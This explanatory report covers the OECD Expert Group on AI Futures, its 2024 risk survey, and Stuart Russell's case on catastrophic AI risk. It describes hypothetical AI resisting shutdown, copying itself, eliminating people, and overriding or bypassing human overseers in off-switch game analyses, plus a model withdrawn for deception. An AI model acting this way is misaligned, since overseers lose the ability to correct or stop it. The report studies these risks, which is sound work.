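# The co-chairs of the OECD Expert Group on AI Futures and their views on AI risk

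## What is the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, and who has led it?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) convened the Expert Group on AI Futures in July 2023 to advise governments on what artificial intelligence may bring in the medium and long term. Its members come from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Three people have led it: Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein, a German government official. The group's main product is *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, a November 2024 OECD report on which benefits, risks and policies deserve governments' attention first.

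The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation with 38 member countries, most of them wealthy. Its advice on AI is not binding, but governments use it, and wording from its papers can end up in national policy. In 2019 its members adopted the OECD AI Principles, which the OECD describes as the world's first intergovernmental standards on AI. The OECD also does work for the G7, a group of large democracies. It runs the framework through which companies report on how they follow the G7's code of conduct for AI developers (OECD, 2025), and G7 leaders have committed to drawing up a blueprint for AI adoption with its help.

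The OECD was considering long-term AI risk before the group existed. In October 2022, its staff held a closed workshop on emerging AI risks with a few experts from industry and academia, as part of a wider initiative on "Emerging Global Existential Risks" (OECD, 2023). The new group's 2023 concept note is broader, covering milestones in advanced AI, medium- and long-term benefits and risks, policies to address both, and good practice in AI safety. The group was to use strategic foresight, which means planning for several possible futures, often with scenarios, instead of predicting one.

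The OECD wrote in the same note that views differ on how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) is and when it might come, but that experts broadly agree its possibility "should be planned for" and its risks mitigated well in advance. Someone who thinks AGI improbable can accept this as a matter of prudence. This agreement did not settle much inside the group, whose members disagreed from their first meeting about AGI and about how much attention it deserves compared with present harms.

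AGI has no agreed definition. In the concept note, it is the stage at which AI could exceed human-level intelligence across a broad spectrum of activities, while a later summary of the group's discussions sets the slightly lower bar of "human-level or greater". Misalignment means that an AI system pursues an objective that differs from what people want. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, so a misaligned system is still under control if its operators can switch it off. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a whole society or more, up to human extinction. Misalignment could lead to such harm, but so could a person who deliberately misuses a system that follows instructions.

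### The three co-chairs

Russell is a professor of computer science at Berkeley and directs the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, which studies how to build AI systems that serve human interests. Rossi, also a computer scientist, is an IBM Fellow and the company's AI Ethics Global Leader. Schönstein works in public policy and economics. When the group first met, he headed strategic foresight and analysis at the German Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs. He moved to the Federal Chancellery the same year to head its division for general digital policy. He had earlier worked as an economist at the OECD, according to *Michael Schönstein*, a short biography from Progressive Governance. The co-chairs thus came from a university, a company and a government, but none came from civil society, from which the OECD also drew members.

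All three appear to have kept those posts. An organisation chart from the German federal government (Bundesregierung, 2026) shows Schönstein in charge of the Chancellery's digital policy division on 15 June 2026. An OECD paper of February 2026 lists Russell as a professor at Berkeley. The OECD's most recent listing for Rossi, in the summary of a March 2025 meeting, still gives her IBM title.

A fourth person, Sebastian Hallensleben, served as acting co-chair for one meeting, on 25 June 2024, because Schönstein could not attend. Hallensleben was head of digitalisation and AI at the German engineering association VDE and co-chair of a separate OECD group on AI risk and accountability. The meeting summary still names Schönstein as co-chair.

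### Who did the work

In their announcement on the OECD's website, the day before the first meeting, the co-chairs wrote that they had spent several months with OECD staff looking for members who differed in gender, geography, expertise and "positions on current debates in the AI community". They described expert opinion on AI's future as ranging from a golden age to an extinction-level risk. The group began with 54 experts from at least 21 countries, about a third of them women, according to the OECD's summary of the meeting on 13 July 2023. The participants included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who writes on existential risk, and staff of OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. They also included Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights organisation Access Now, whose organisations work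 mainly on harms that AI already causes. By June 2024 the group had more than 65 members.

Under the concept note, the group was to meet for 90 minutes every six to eight weeks. It met about half that often, holding six official meetings between July 2023 and November 2024 and a seventh in March 2025. Members did much of their work between meetings, by filling in questionnaires and commenting on drafts.

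The OECD Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, did most of the writing and analysis through two units, the OECD.AI Policy Observatory and the Strategic Foresight Unit. For the survey behind the 2024 report, staff compiled the items with members' help, administered the questionnaire and presented the results in September 2023, while the co-chairs led the discussion (OECD, 2024). The draft report went to members for comment, then back to the Secretariat, and then to the Working Party on AI Governance, the body of national delegates that oversees the OECD's AI work. Because so many people worked on or reviewed the report, no sentence in it can safely be read as the opinion of Russell, Rossi or Schönstein.

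The co-chairs had more say over the agenda. They and the Secretariat proposed topics and drew up the work plan. At the June 2024 meeting, Rossi presented their ideas for a second year under the motto "narrow, deep, and unique", by which she meant work where the group and the OECD had an advantage over others. The OECD reports that the candidates included risk thresholds for AI, increasingly autonomous AI agents, and a study of why members disagreed about loss of control. Russell urged members to offer unexplored ideas and to look beyond immediate issues. When a member wanted more on national security, the Secretariat pointed out that defence lies outside the OECD's remit.

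Nearly all of this took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it. The published summaries attribute opinions to "one expert" or "some participants", so a remark about losing control of AI could have come from Russell or any of several dozen other people. The summaries name the co-chairs, but almost always as chairs or presenters of a shared proposal. The one exception is the meeting of 9 November 2023, an exercise in exploring scenarios, for which the OECD published an attributed summary and a recording. Otherwise, the co-chairs' own views on catastrophic risk have to come from their articles, interviews and public testimony.

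### Forecasts, analogies and thresholds

While the 2024 report was in draft, the group took on several other projects. For one of them, the Strategic Foresight Unit worked with the forecasting company Hypermind to estimate the probabilities of future AI benefits and risks that the group had identified. They planned to compare the experts' estimates with those of "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records who need not know much about AI. Members were to receive invitations in July 2024. The comparison would have been a useful check, since AI experts have not been shown to be good at forecasting, but the summaries of the group's next two meetings contain no results.

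Another project examined analogies between governing AI and governing nuclear energy or biological weapons. Members had already argued about these analogies in September 2023. One thought the nuclear comparison did more harm than good because AI's effects on society are invisible. Others replied that radiation is invisible too. A draft paper was under way by June 2024, but it is also missing from the later summaries.

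The work on thresholds is better documented. A threshold is a point, set in advance, beyond which an AI system calls for extra precautions. It can be based on the computing power used to train a model ("training compute"), what the model can do, or the estimated probability and severity of harm. In July 2024 the Secretariat opened the OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* on behalf of the three co-chairs, and it drew 45 participants. A survey of experts followed that autumn, and 166 of the 379 people invited took part (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). Respondents rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The invitations went well beyond the expert group, with 268 sent to the OECD's whole network of AI experts and 111 to researchers outside it.

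Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has crossed a threshold (a mean of 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They firmly rejected leaving the decision to AI companies alone (−1.43) and, more mildly, leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They disagreed most about training compute. It is easy to measure, but 25 participants in the public consultation called it an imperfect proxy for risk, and 26 wanted compute thresholds used only alongside other kinds of threshold.

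Views differed partly by employer. Schuett and colleagues found that respondents from companies leaned slightly against using compute thresholds to select systems for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while other respondents were in favour (0.79). The gap was nearly as wide on separate thresholds for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify (−0.42 against 0.52). Self-interest may explain part of this, since companies would bear the cost of both measures, but people who build models may also know better how easily developers can get around a compute limit. Only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, so the exact figures are uncertain.

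The questionnaire also failed to ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool in the first place, as its designers acknowledge. Members of the expert group raised that point when they saw the early results in November 2024. They noted that a speed limit makes sense because danger rises steeply above a certain speed, but that not every AI risk behaves like that. The discussion continued outside the group at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute convened a session on the subject, described in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

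### The turn to scenarios, and the group since 2025

The group's institutional home changed in 2024, when the OECD combined its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative with its own membership, under the GPAI name. The joint body is still active, and the OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026) records a meeting of ministers that February. The expert group met on 14 November 2024, straight after a GPAI plenary, and the project proposals for 2025 came from Yuko Harayama, the head of GPAI's expert support centre in Tokyo. According to the OECD's summary, she suggested work on AI agents, on red lines (uses or behaviours of AI that are prohibited outright) in high-risk industries, and on designing AI to be safe from the start. Members liked the proposals but favoured work on scenarios, which they thought the group did best. These would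 cover first how AI's capabilities might develop, then the effects on particular sectors.

On 17 March 2025 the same three co-chairs put this into practice. Schönstein presented a plan for four scenarios, from a plateau in capabilities to a transformative advance, and Russell led the discussion. According to the OECD (2025), several members objected that ordering the scenarios only by AI capability left out politics, economics and how widely AI would spread. Others replied that scenarios must be narrow to be comparable. The proposed solution was to begin with the technology and add the context later. Members also questioned the target year, 2035, because AI might advance too fast for such a distant date to help policymakers. Rossi presented a companion study of "agentic" AI, systems that can act in the world with some independence, and has co-written a post on the subject for the OECD's AI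 website.

The scenarios appeared in February 2026 as *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, with the target year brought forward. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), all OECD staff, wrote it, and the expert group reviewed it. Their four scenarios differ mainly in how much AI can do alone by 2030:

- Progress stalls: AI quickly does many tasks that take a person hours, but it is unreliable and needs a lot of human support.
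- Progress slows: AI handles well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days.
- Progress continues: AI completes many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month.
- Progress accelerates: AI matches or surpasses people in cognitive work and pursues broad goals on its own.

Hobbs and colleagues considered all four scenarios plausible and declined to assign them probabilities. Russell was one of the nine experts they interviewed. The interviewees' expectations for 2030 fell around the two middle scenarios, but the paper only summarises their answers, so readers cannot identify Russell's own forecast. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence only up to October 2025, so their judgement of what is plausible does not account for what AI systems have done since.

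It is unclear whether the group still meets. In January 2026, the OECD's list of meeting summaries ended with March 2025, and the only later activity on record is the review of the scenario paper. The OECD's *AI Futures* page still described the group in the present tense in late November 2026, but it named no chairs and listed no meeting after November 2023, so it is weak evidence that the group is still active. There is no known announcement of a change of leadership, nor any confirmation that Russell, Rossi and Schönstein are still co-chairs. The last document to name them as co-chairs is the March 2025 summary.

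## What did the 2024 report conclude, and how were its priorities chosen?

The OECD published *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* on 14 November 2024. It sets out ten benefits, ten risks and ten policy priorities for governments, and reviews what governments already do about them and where gaps remain. The risks include misalignment but not loss of control. The lists developed from a 2023 survey in which the expert group's members scored a much longer set of items and disagreed sharply about loss of control.

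The OECD's *AI’s potential futures*, a summary on its AI website, gives these ten risks:

- cyberattacks that AI makes easier and more sophisticated
- manipulation and disinformation
- races between companies or countries that put speed ahead of safety
- AI systems whose objectives do not match what people want
- excessive concentration of power
- serious incidents in critical systems such as healthcare, finance and energy
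- invasive surveillance
- governments' inability to keep up with the technology
- opaque systems that make it hard to hold anyone accountable
- worsening inequality

The ten policy priorities are:

- clear rules, especially on who is liable when AI causes harm
- bans or limits on harmful uses ("red lines")
- disclosure of how developers built and tested their systems
- risk management throughout a system's life
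- international cooperation to curb races
- funding for AI safety research
- retraining for workers
- a stronger role for civil society
- measures against excessive concentration of power
- policies aimed at particular benefits, for example in healthcare

The benefits range from faster scientific discovery and higher productivity to better jobs and more accountable institutions.

Although the report is about the future, its summary describes all ten risks as "present today". Several are mild now but might become severe. Surveillance, for example, ranges from facial recognition to authoritarian misuse. The summary mentions AGI only once, among the benefits. Some estimates put AI's contribution to world output at 1–7% by 2033, while a "speculative ten-fold increase" over several decades would depend on AGI.

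### How the survey worked

According to the OECD, the survey had 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 "solutions", meaning policies and other measures. From August 2023, members gave each item two scores from 0 to 10, so a complete response required 262 scores. Some members thought the survey would need to be shorter for a wider audience.

The first score was for how important it is that governments focus on the item. Members had to weigh the size of the possible impact and its probability. A score of 4 meant "somewhat important", 6 meant important but not among the most important, 8 meant among the most important issues for governments and the international community, and 10 meant the single most important issue.

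The second score, actionability, measured how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve over the next 10 to 20 years, assuming they had the political will. A 0 meant governments could do nothing useful, even together. A 5 meant they might succeed in part, or only with unusual effort. A 10 meant they could almost certainly deal with nearly all of the item.

Staff plotted the two scores against each other, which sorted the items into four groups. They later softened three of the groups' names:

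| | High actionability | Low actionability |
|---|---|---|
| **High importance** | Policy opportunities (originally "low-hanging fruit") | Heightened attention needed (originally "dedicated attention needed") |
| **Low importance** | Nice to haves | Not high priority (originally "not worth it") |

A hypothetical risk with average scores of 8 for importance and 3 for actionability would fall under "heightened attention needed", because members would consider it serious but doubt that governments could do much about it. Members asked the OECD to make clear that low actionability means action is difficult, not that the item is a low priority. The Secretariat agreed to explain this in its publications.

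Because averages don't show disagreement, staff also calculated the variance of each item's scores, the average squared distance from the mean. In a second invented example, three members score one risk 7, 8 and 9 for importance, and another 4, 10 and 10. Both risks have a mean of 8, so they look equally important on the chart, but the variance is about 0.7 for the first and 8 for the second. The members broadly agree about the first risk, but one considers the second only somewhat important while the other two give it the highest possible score.

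### From the scores to the top tens

The scores members saw in September 2023 were provisional, since more answers arrived later. By June 2024 the group was working with 38 risks, 21 benefits and 66 policy options, perhaps because staff had merged overlapping items. According to the OECD, Rossi told members that month that the report would cover the ten "most important" items of each kind, which suggests that items were chosen for importance rather than actionability.

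For the November 2023 scenario exercise, staff had used a stricter filter, starting with items that were in the top 20% for importance and in the upper half of the actionability scale. The hypothetical risk that scored 8 for importance and 3 for actionability would have failed on actionability, but it could still have reached the report's top ten.

The final policy list was probably not a simple printout of the ranking. The OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024), a chapter of its *Digital Economy Outlook*, names five solutions that surveyed members agreed were the most important:

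- liability rules for harm caused by AI
- a duty for AI systems to disclose that they are AI when they interact with people
- research on evaluating AI systems and preventing accidents and misuse
- red lines
- controlled training and deployment of high-risk models

The ten priorities include clear counterparts to the earlier proposals on liability, red lines and research. The disclosure priority differs from the earlier proposal, at least in the OECD's summary, because it covers how developers built and tested their models. Controlled training has no priority of its own. The closest match is risk management, which is weaker because a developer can follow a risk management procedure and still decide for itself what to train. Members, staff and national delegates all reviewed the draft, so the change could have come from any of them.

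### The entries that bear on catastrophe

Misaligned objectives is the only one of the ten risks for which the OECD's summary mentions "possible catastrophic consequences", but the example given is an AI system that screens job applications and repeats the discrimination in the past hiring decisions it learned from. The OECD warns that such mismatches could do more harm as AI becomes more autonomous and more embedded in society. The entry is broad enough that someone worried about biased hiring and someone worried about human extinction could both score it highly.

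Loss of control did not have such broad support. *The future of artificial intelligence* describes the survey results in words, without giving scores. Respondents ranked the lack of robust methods for aligning AI with human values among the most important risks, but they rated loss of control as both one of the most important and one of the least important. If, for example, half the members gave a risk 10 and the other half gave it 2, the mean would be 6, "important, but not among the most important", a rating that nobody gave. Such a split probably helps explain why loss of control is missing from the top ten.

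The two results are compatible because a member could worry about misalignment and still expect people to notice and correct misaligned systems, after some harm. But people who fear a catastrophe worry that correction will fail, and the top ten has no separate entry for that.

Racing and concentration of power appear on both lists, as risks and as things for policy to prevent. Racing makes other risks worse, because a developer that fears falling behind has a reason to test less and release sooner. To counter it, the OECD proposes that governments set global safety standards together. Concentration of power could lead to disaster even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. According to the summary, some experts argue that whoever controls key AI systems could turn market power into political power and use it for mass surveillance or subjugation.

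The remedies for these two risks conflict. The OECD recommends countering concentration with fair competition and technology that is available to all. But more competitors could intensify the race, and wide access to powerful models gives more people the chance to misuse them. Close cooperation between a few leading developers would ease the race but could entrench their position. Safety standards that bind everyone would help with both problems, provided that small developers could afford to comply. The summary does not discuss this trade-off, which is a serious omission for a government that wants to act on both priorities.

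At the June 2024 meeting, a member also suggested that companies renting out computing power could suspend customers whose activity looks suspicious, somewhat as banks act when a card payment looks fraudulent. The companies could then step in while someone is building or running a system, without waiting for harm. But this would give them more authority, and other members at the meeting were already worried about how much influence comes with controlling computing power.

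The red lines in the OECD's summary ban applications that could severely infringe human rights or are prone to misuse. They do not limit how capable a system may become, so they do little against a misaligned system that causes harm during a permitted use or before its release. Survey respondents agreed less about moratoriums or bans on advanced AI, and about international declarations on the risks of AGI. In September 2023, members seemed to agree that a full ban on advanced AI would be harmful, while more controlled release might help.

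Safety research is the priority that most directly addresses misalignment. The OECD wants governments to fund work on alignment, interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and testing for dangerous capabilities. This follows from the survey, where members worried about missing methods, because new methods come from research. Funding research does not settle what governments should do if AI's capabilities advance faster than the research.

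### The dispute over AGI

By June 2024 members had argued about AGI for almost a year, and it came up throughout that month's meeting. Several wanted the group to do more, and asked what would happen if AGI arrived by 2027 or sooner, as some experts and industry leaders predicted, and how governments could prepare. Several participants called for a dedicated stream of work on AGI scenarios, covering how to align such systems with human preferences and how people could keep control of them. Members also recognised that AI companies had made AGI their stated mission and that the press covered it heavily, so policymakers would need help understanding the debate whatever the group thought of it.

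Several other members thought AGI already got too much attention from both doomsayers and utopians. One member was willing to discuss it but did not want it to dominate, arguing that early reactions to generative AI may have overestimated the technology, that narrower systems could cause tremendous problems without reaching AGI, and that large technology companies often promoted the subject to attract funding. Another member wanted the group to look first at the evidence for each risk and concentrate on the risks with the best empirical support and the largest impact.

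A company's financial motive is a reason to check its predictions, but it does not make them false. The demand for evidence is a stronger objection, because without some standard of proof any frightening story could take up a government's time. But this demand favours risks that have already caused harm, and a risk whose first clear instance would be a catastrophe cannot meet it in the same way. The fairest test for such a risk is whether its components appear earlier and on a smaller scale, for example when AI systems pursue goals in ways their developers did not intend.

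The two sides also disagreed about whether AGI is a coherent idea, which affects the debate about loss of control. *The future of artificial intelligence* calls AGI "the level of advancement hypothesised as needed" for scenarios in which machines resist being switched off. It cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun for the view that AGI may be exceedingly hard to achieve, which would make worry about misalignment premature. If loss of control requires AGI, anyone who doubts AGI can set aside loss of control too. But it may not require AGI, since a system that acts with little supervision, has access to important infrastructure and is hard to monitor might escape correction even if it performs poorly at many human tasks.

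Some experts had already proposed avoiding the argument about AGI by using the term "artificial capable intelligence", which covers systems that could transform society and need minimal human supervision but may fall short of AGI. One member recommended the term to the group in September 2023. When the group discussed AI agents in June 2024, some members saw them as a possible route to AGI, but the OECD recorded that agents could pose significant risks even if they weren't. This is a more useful starting point for policy because a government can test what an agent does without first settling what general intelligence is.

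The disagreement remained when the group met on 14 November 2024, the day the report came out. The research company Emerj, whose chief executive Daniel Faggella attended, reported that some participants worried about losing control of advanced AI but that most hesitated to make it a near-term focus. This is one attendee's impression, published by his own company, but it is consistent with the survey.

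### How well did the method work?

Members criticised the survey as soon as they saw the first results. Some noted that people favour what they already know, and thought that safety was easy for respondents to grasp. They said this might explain why certain AI safety items scored so strongly and why risks scored somewhat higher than benefits. If they were right, the bias raised the scores of some risks that sceptics considered overrated, and risks that nobody had yet clearly imagined could not score well. The Secretariat replied that later work would be narrower and use hypothetical scenarios to ground people's thinking, but the scenario exercise took place in November 2023, months after members had started scoring.

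A second objection was that the survey covered impact but barely covered speed. Society has more time to respond to a gradual change than to a sudden one, even if their eventual impact is the same. This matters most for loss of control, since the usual argument that it is a risk includes the possibility that AI improves faster than people can react. The Secretariat replied that its planned forecasting work would focus more on time horizons.

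Members wanted to understand their disagreements as well as measure them. One proposal was to repeat the survey later to see whether anyone had changed their mind, and the Secretariat promised to consider whether this would be feasible and useful. Another was to use the Oxford Process, in which scholars debate a disputed subject until they agree on a fair description of what divides them. The Secretariat noted this idea and pointed out that members could check drafts to make sure they described the debates fairly. Checking drafts is a weaker safeguard than the Oxford Process, because a draft can describe a disagreement fairly without explaining its cause.

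The definitions also had problems. Importance combined the size of an impact with its probability, so two members could both give a risk 6 when one expected a moderate harm almost for certain and the other saw a tiny chance of extinction. Their scores would have zero variance even though they disagreed about both size and probability. Actionability assumed political will and counted only the efforts of like-minded countries. In a race between rival powers, political will is much of what is missing in practice, and the definition left out the rivals' efforts.

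The top tens record a small group's views, largely from the first year after ChatGPT's release, on what governments should attend to. The co-chairs and OECD staff had picked the group for its diversity. The lists therefore don't measure how dangerous each risk is, and a different mix of members could have produced different ones, especially for items on which members disagreed.

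## What does Stuart Russell say about catastrophic risk, and how good is his argument?

Russell argues that if developers use today's methods to build AI more capable than people, people will probably lose control of it and could die out. He thinks superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) can be safe, but only if it is designed differently, so that it stays uncertain about what people want. His argument gives good reason to distrust a powerful machine with a fixed goal, but it is less useful for predicting when such machines will arrive. His remedy also does not yet fit the language models that companies sell.

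### From a fixed goal to a loss of control

The first edition of Russell's textbook, published in the mid-1990s, had a chapter on what would happen if AI research succeeded. At the time he thought dangerous systems were very far off and that researchers would find safeguards on the way. He told the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that his view changed during a sabbatical in Paris from 2012 to 2014, when he saw that a route to AGI might emerge and began working on how people could keep control of such systems.

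Russell's argument starts from what he calls the "standard model" of AI. A person specifies an objective, such as winning a chess game or getting to the airport, and the machine works out how to achieve it. He explained the idea in an October 2026 interview with the technology publication The Information. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) summarises the interview in Ukrainian. He said the model worked well in laboratories, where a robot might only drive to the lift or greet a visitor, and people could foresee most of the consequences.

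In the real world a machine has many more options, and people cannot list everything they care about. Russell calls this the King Midas problem. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and it did, including his food, his drink and his family. The wish was clear, but it left out almost everything else he valued. Such an omission is more dangerous when the machine is more capable, because it can find more ways to reach the stated goal, including ways that destroy something the goal didn't mention. The hiring system in the OECD's entry on misaligned objectives is a mild case.

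People would normally switch off a machine with a bad objective and fix it. But a machine that is off achieves nothing, so almost any objective gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. In Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The machine only has to foresee that shutdown would block its goal and have some way to prevent it, so it doesn't need a survival instinct. A chess program can do neither, so this part of the argument applies only to systems that can plan and act in the world.

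In a June 2026 interview with *Der Spiegel*, Russell described how a conflict between people and AI might go. According to an English summary, osna.fm's *AI Apocalypse Warning*, he said that people would try to shut AI down once they noticed they were losing control, and that the machines would have every incentive to resist, perhaps by eliminating us. They could copy themselves, influence billions of people at once, and take over weapons or biological laboratories. He is less specific about how humanity would end. In an interview with Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he speculated that a superintelligence might suck the heat out of the atmosphere. Nobody can check that scenario, but his case doesn't depend on it, because a beginner can expect to lose to a chess grandmaster without knowing how. The comparison assumes that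 the machine is far more capable than people.

Today's language models only partly fit the first step of Russell's argument. Developers set training objectives, such as predicting the next word or producing answers that people rate highly, and a flawed objective can do harm. Russell told the Estonian broadcaster ERR in November 2026 that chatbots trained to please users may give them the answers they want, even false ones, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). But the finished model may not pursue its training objective, or any single objective. In the Spiegel interview, Russell said that even developers are now unsure what goals their systems have. Not knowing a system's goal is no safer than stating the goal badly, as Midas did, but it is a different problem.

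### The remedy: a machine that is unsure what people want

In late September 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. He added that he had first used the term "alignment" for AI's goals in 2014 and now regretted it, as InternetUA reports. He thinks the word makes people believe the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable. He does not rule out safe AI, and proposes a machine that aims to give people what they want, is uncertain what that is, and learns from what they do.

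Russell and three colleagues had shown a decade earlier why such a machine might accept shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models one machine and one person. The machine moves first. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to approve it or switch the machine off.

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The person knows which value is correct, but the machine has only the probabilities.

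| Machine's choice | If the action is good (0.8) | If the action is bad (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let a faultless person decide | +10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting at once, because the person blocks the bad action. The machine's goal is to do what is best for the person, so it waits. The result does not depend on these numbers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never the worse choice when the person always decides correctly, and that it is better whenever the machine is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad.

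This works only because the machine is uncertain. If it were sure the action was worth +10, it would gain nothing by asking, and even a tiny chance that the person would wrongly stop it would be a reason to act at once. A machine with a fixed objective is always in this position.

### Does the remedy survive the objections?

People make mistakes, and if the person in the example makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 8 × (1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 8 − 12*e*. With an error rate of 10%, waiting is worth 6.8, which is still more than the 4 from acting at once. Once *e* exceeds 1/3, waiting is worth less than 4 and the machine does better to ignore the person. This limit falls as the machine becomes more confident, from 33% when it puts the probability that the action is good at 0.8 to about 2% when it puts it at 0.99.

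Russell and his co-authors accept this and think a machine sometimes should not defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They also modelled a person who errs mainly when little is at stake, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. But the machine judges how reliable people are, and if it underestimates them, it will override them when they are right. Designers cannot avoid this by making the machine extremely uncertain, because then it could not identify which actions were worth proposing.

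A more damaging objection is that the machine's model of human values might be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the person knows which. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the machine values the −50 outcome at +54. With this error, the machine always prefers the risky action, and an order to shut down gives it no reason to stop. The disaster happens in 5% of cases and loses 2.5 on average, which is more than the machine could gain even if everything else went perfectly.

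Carey then hard-coded the machine to obey a shutdown order, whatever it calculated. The average result rose to 0.9, but the losses returned if the machine could avoid the point where it would receive the order. An off switch is meant for when everything else has failed, so a proof that assumes a correct model of human values leaves out the most important case.

The 2016 paper had already listed faulty models as a subject for future work. Russell's recent proposals also partly answer Carey. In the ERR interview, he said that a universal shutdown mechanism for AI agents would be hard to build but necessary. It would need a cryptographic code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or remove by copying itself. This is the kind of safeguard Carey wanted, because it does not require the machine to understand human values correctly. Russell therefore does not rely on uncertainty alone.

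He has helped to find another weakness himself. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, which Russell co-wrote, dropped the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. In their main example, an assistant has code to delete a person's files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

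- Old code on the old system works, for a value of +3.
- New code on the new system works faster, for +5.
- Old code on the new system fails harmlessly, for −1.
- New code on the old system crashes the computer, for −5.

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to approve only on the new system, and the average result is 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. So an assistant whose only goal is to get what the person wants will sometimes act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational. The person benefits in this example, but an observer could not easily tell such an assistant from one that acts without asking for bad reasons.

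The problem disappears if the assistant can tell the person everything it knows. That is easy with two versions of some code, but may be impossible for a system that knows far more than its users. Garber and colleagues proved that partly closing this gap in knowledge, by giving the person more information or the assistant less, sometimes makes the assistant defer to the person less often.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives one reason why watching people may not be enough for a machine to learn what they want. If the same action is best under two different goals, a machine that sees someone take it cannot be certain which goal that person has, even if the person never makes a mistake.

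The off-switch game also includes only one person. Russell told ERR that when a machine lacks information, it should put humanity's interests above those of an individual user. This would stop a machine from helping its user harm others. But people disagree about what humanity's interests are, and the game includes no method for settling those disagreements.

The most practical objection is that Russell's remedy does not fit today's language models. In the game, the designer writes the machine's aim and beliefs directly into it, but a language model has no obvious place to put them. Training a model on human ratings makes it better at producing answers people like, which is not the same as giving it an accurate estimate of how uncertain it should be about what they want. Even when a model writes that it is unsure, it can act as if it were certain.

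Russell's remedy is still a research programme, and he does not claim that companies could simply add it to their current products. He told Whitworth that there is "a long, narrow, difficult technology path" to safe superintelligence, and that "it's not the path we're following". In the Spiegel interview he said the necessary safeguards might take up to a decade. His proposals for avoiding catastrophe therefore depend heavily on governments holding back one kind of AI until a safer kind is ready.

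### How likely, and how soon?

Russell has not offered his own probability of extinction. Lawyers asked him about it in December 2025, in testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said it was very difficult to give a reliable percentage, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. He often quotes other people's estimates, which range from 5% to 50%, but he testified that he could not say where the widely quoted figures came from.

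His own numbers are for how much risk would be acceptable. In the testimony he suggested about 1 in 100 million per year. He gave Whitworth a range of 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion. He reasoned that extinction is far worse than a nuclear meltdown, for which he took 1 in 10 million per year as acceptable. In Handelsblatt he said that the acceptable level was probably zero. He also told Whitworth that today's AI is "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Multiplying his range of acceptable risks by those factors would give an actual risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 per year, though he has not presented this as an estimate.

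An advantage of this approach is that people need not agree about the odds. Someone who thinks that an estimate of 10% is a thousand times too high still believes in a risk of 1 in 10,000, far above Russell's limit. But ordinary testing could not show that a new kind of system meets the limit, so a regulator who took it literally could approve almost nothing without something close to a mathematical proof. Russell seems willing to accept that. The Standard's *AI risks* reports that, before the Paris summit of February 2025, he called for "cast-iron guarantees" against mass harm.

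He is also cautious about when AGI will arrive. In December 2025 he said that language models "may have reached pretty much the plateau". In January 2026 he told Handelsblatt that his gut feeling was a 75% chance that the investment bubble would burst before the breakthroughs needed for AGI came. He didn't say when he expected either to happen. In a podcast the following month, he described AGI as several major breakthroughs away, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026). His suggestion of a plateau now looks wrong, because AI has advanced very quickly since then. If he underestimated the pace, there is less time than he thought to develop his alternative.

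The clearest date he has given is for another danger, the misuse of open-weight models. In the ERR interview of November 2026, he warned that these models could be powerful enough within a year to pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people. Users could remove the safeguards and use the models to make biological weapons, and nobody can recall software already in circulation. Because this danger comes from people, the warning could prove right even if machines never resist shutdown.

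### What he asks of governments

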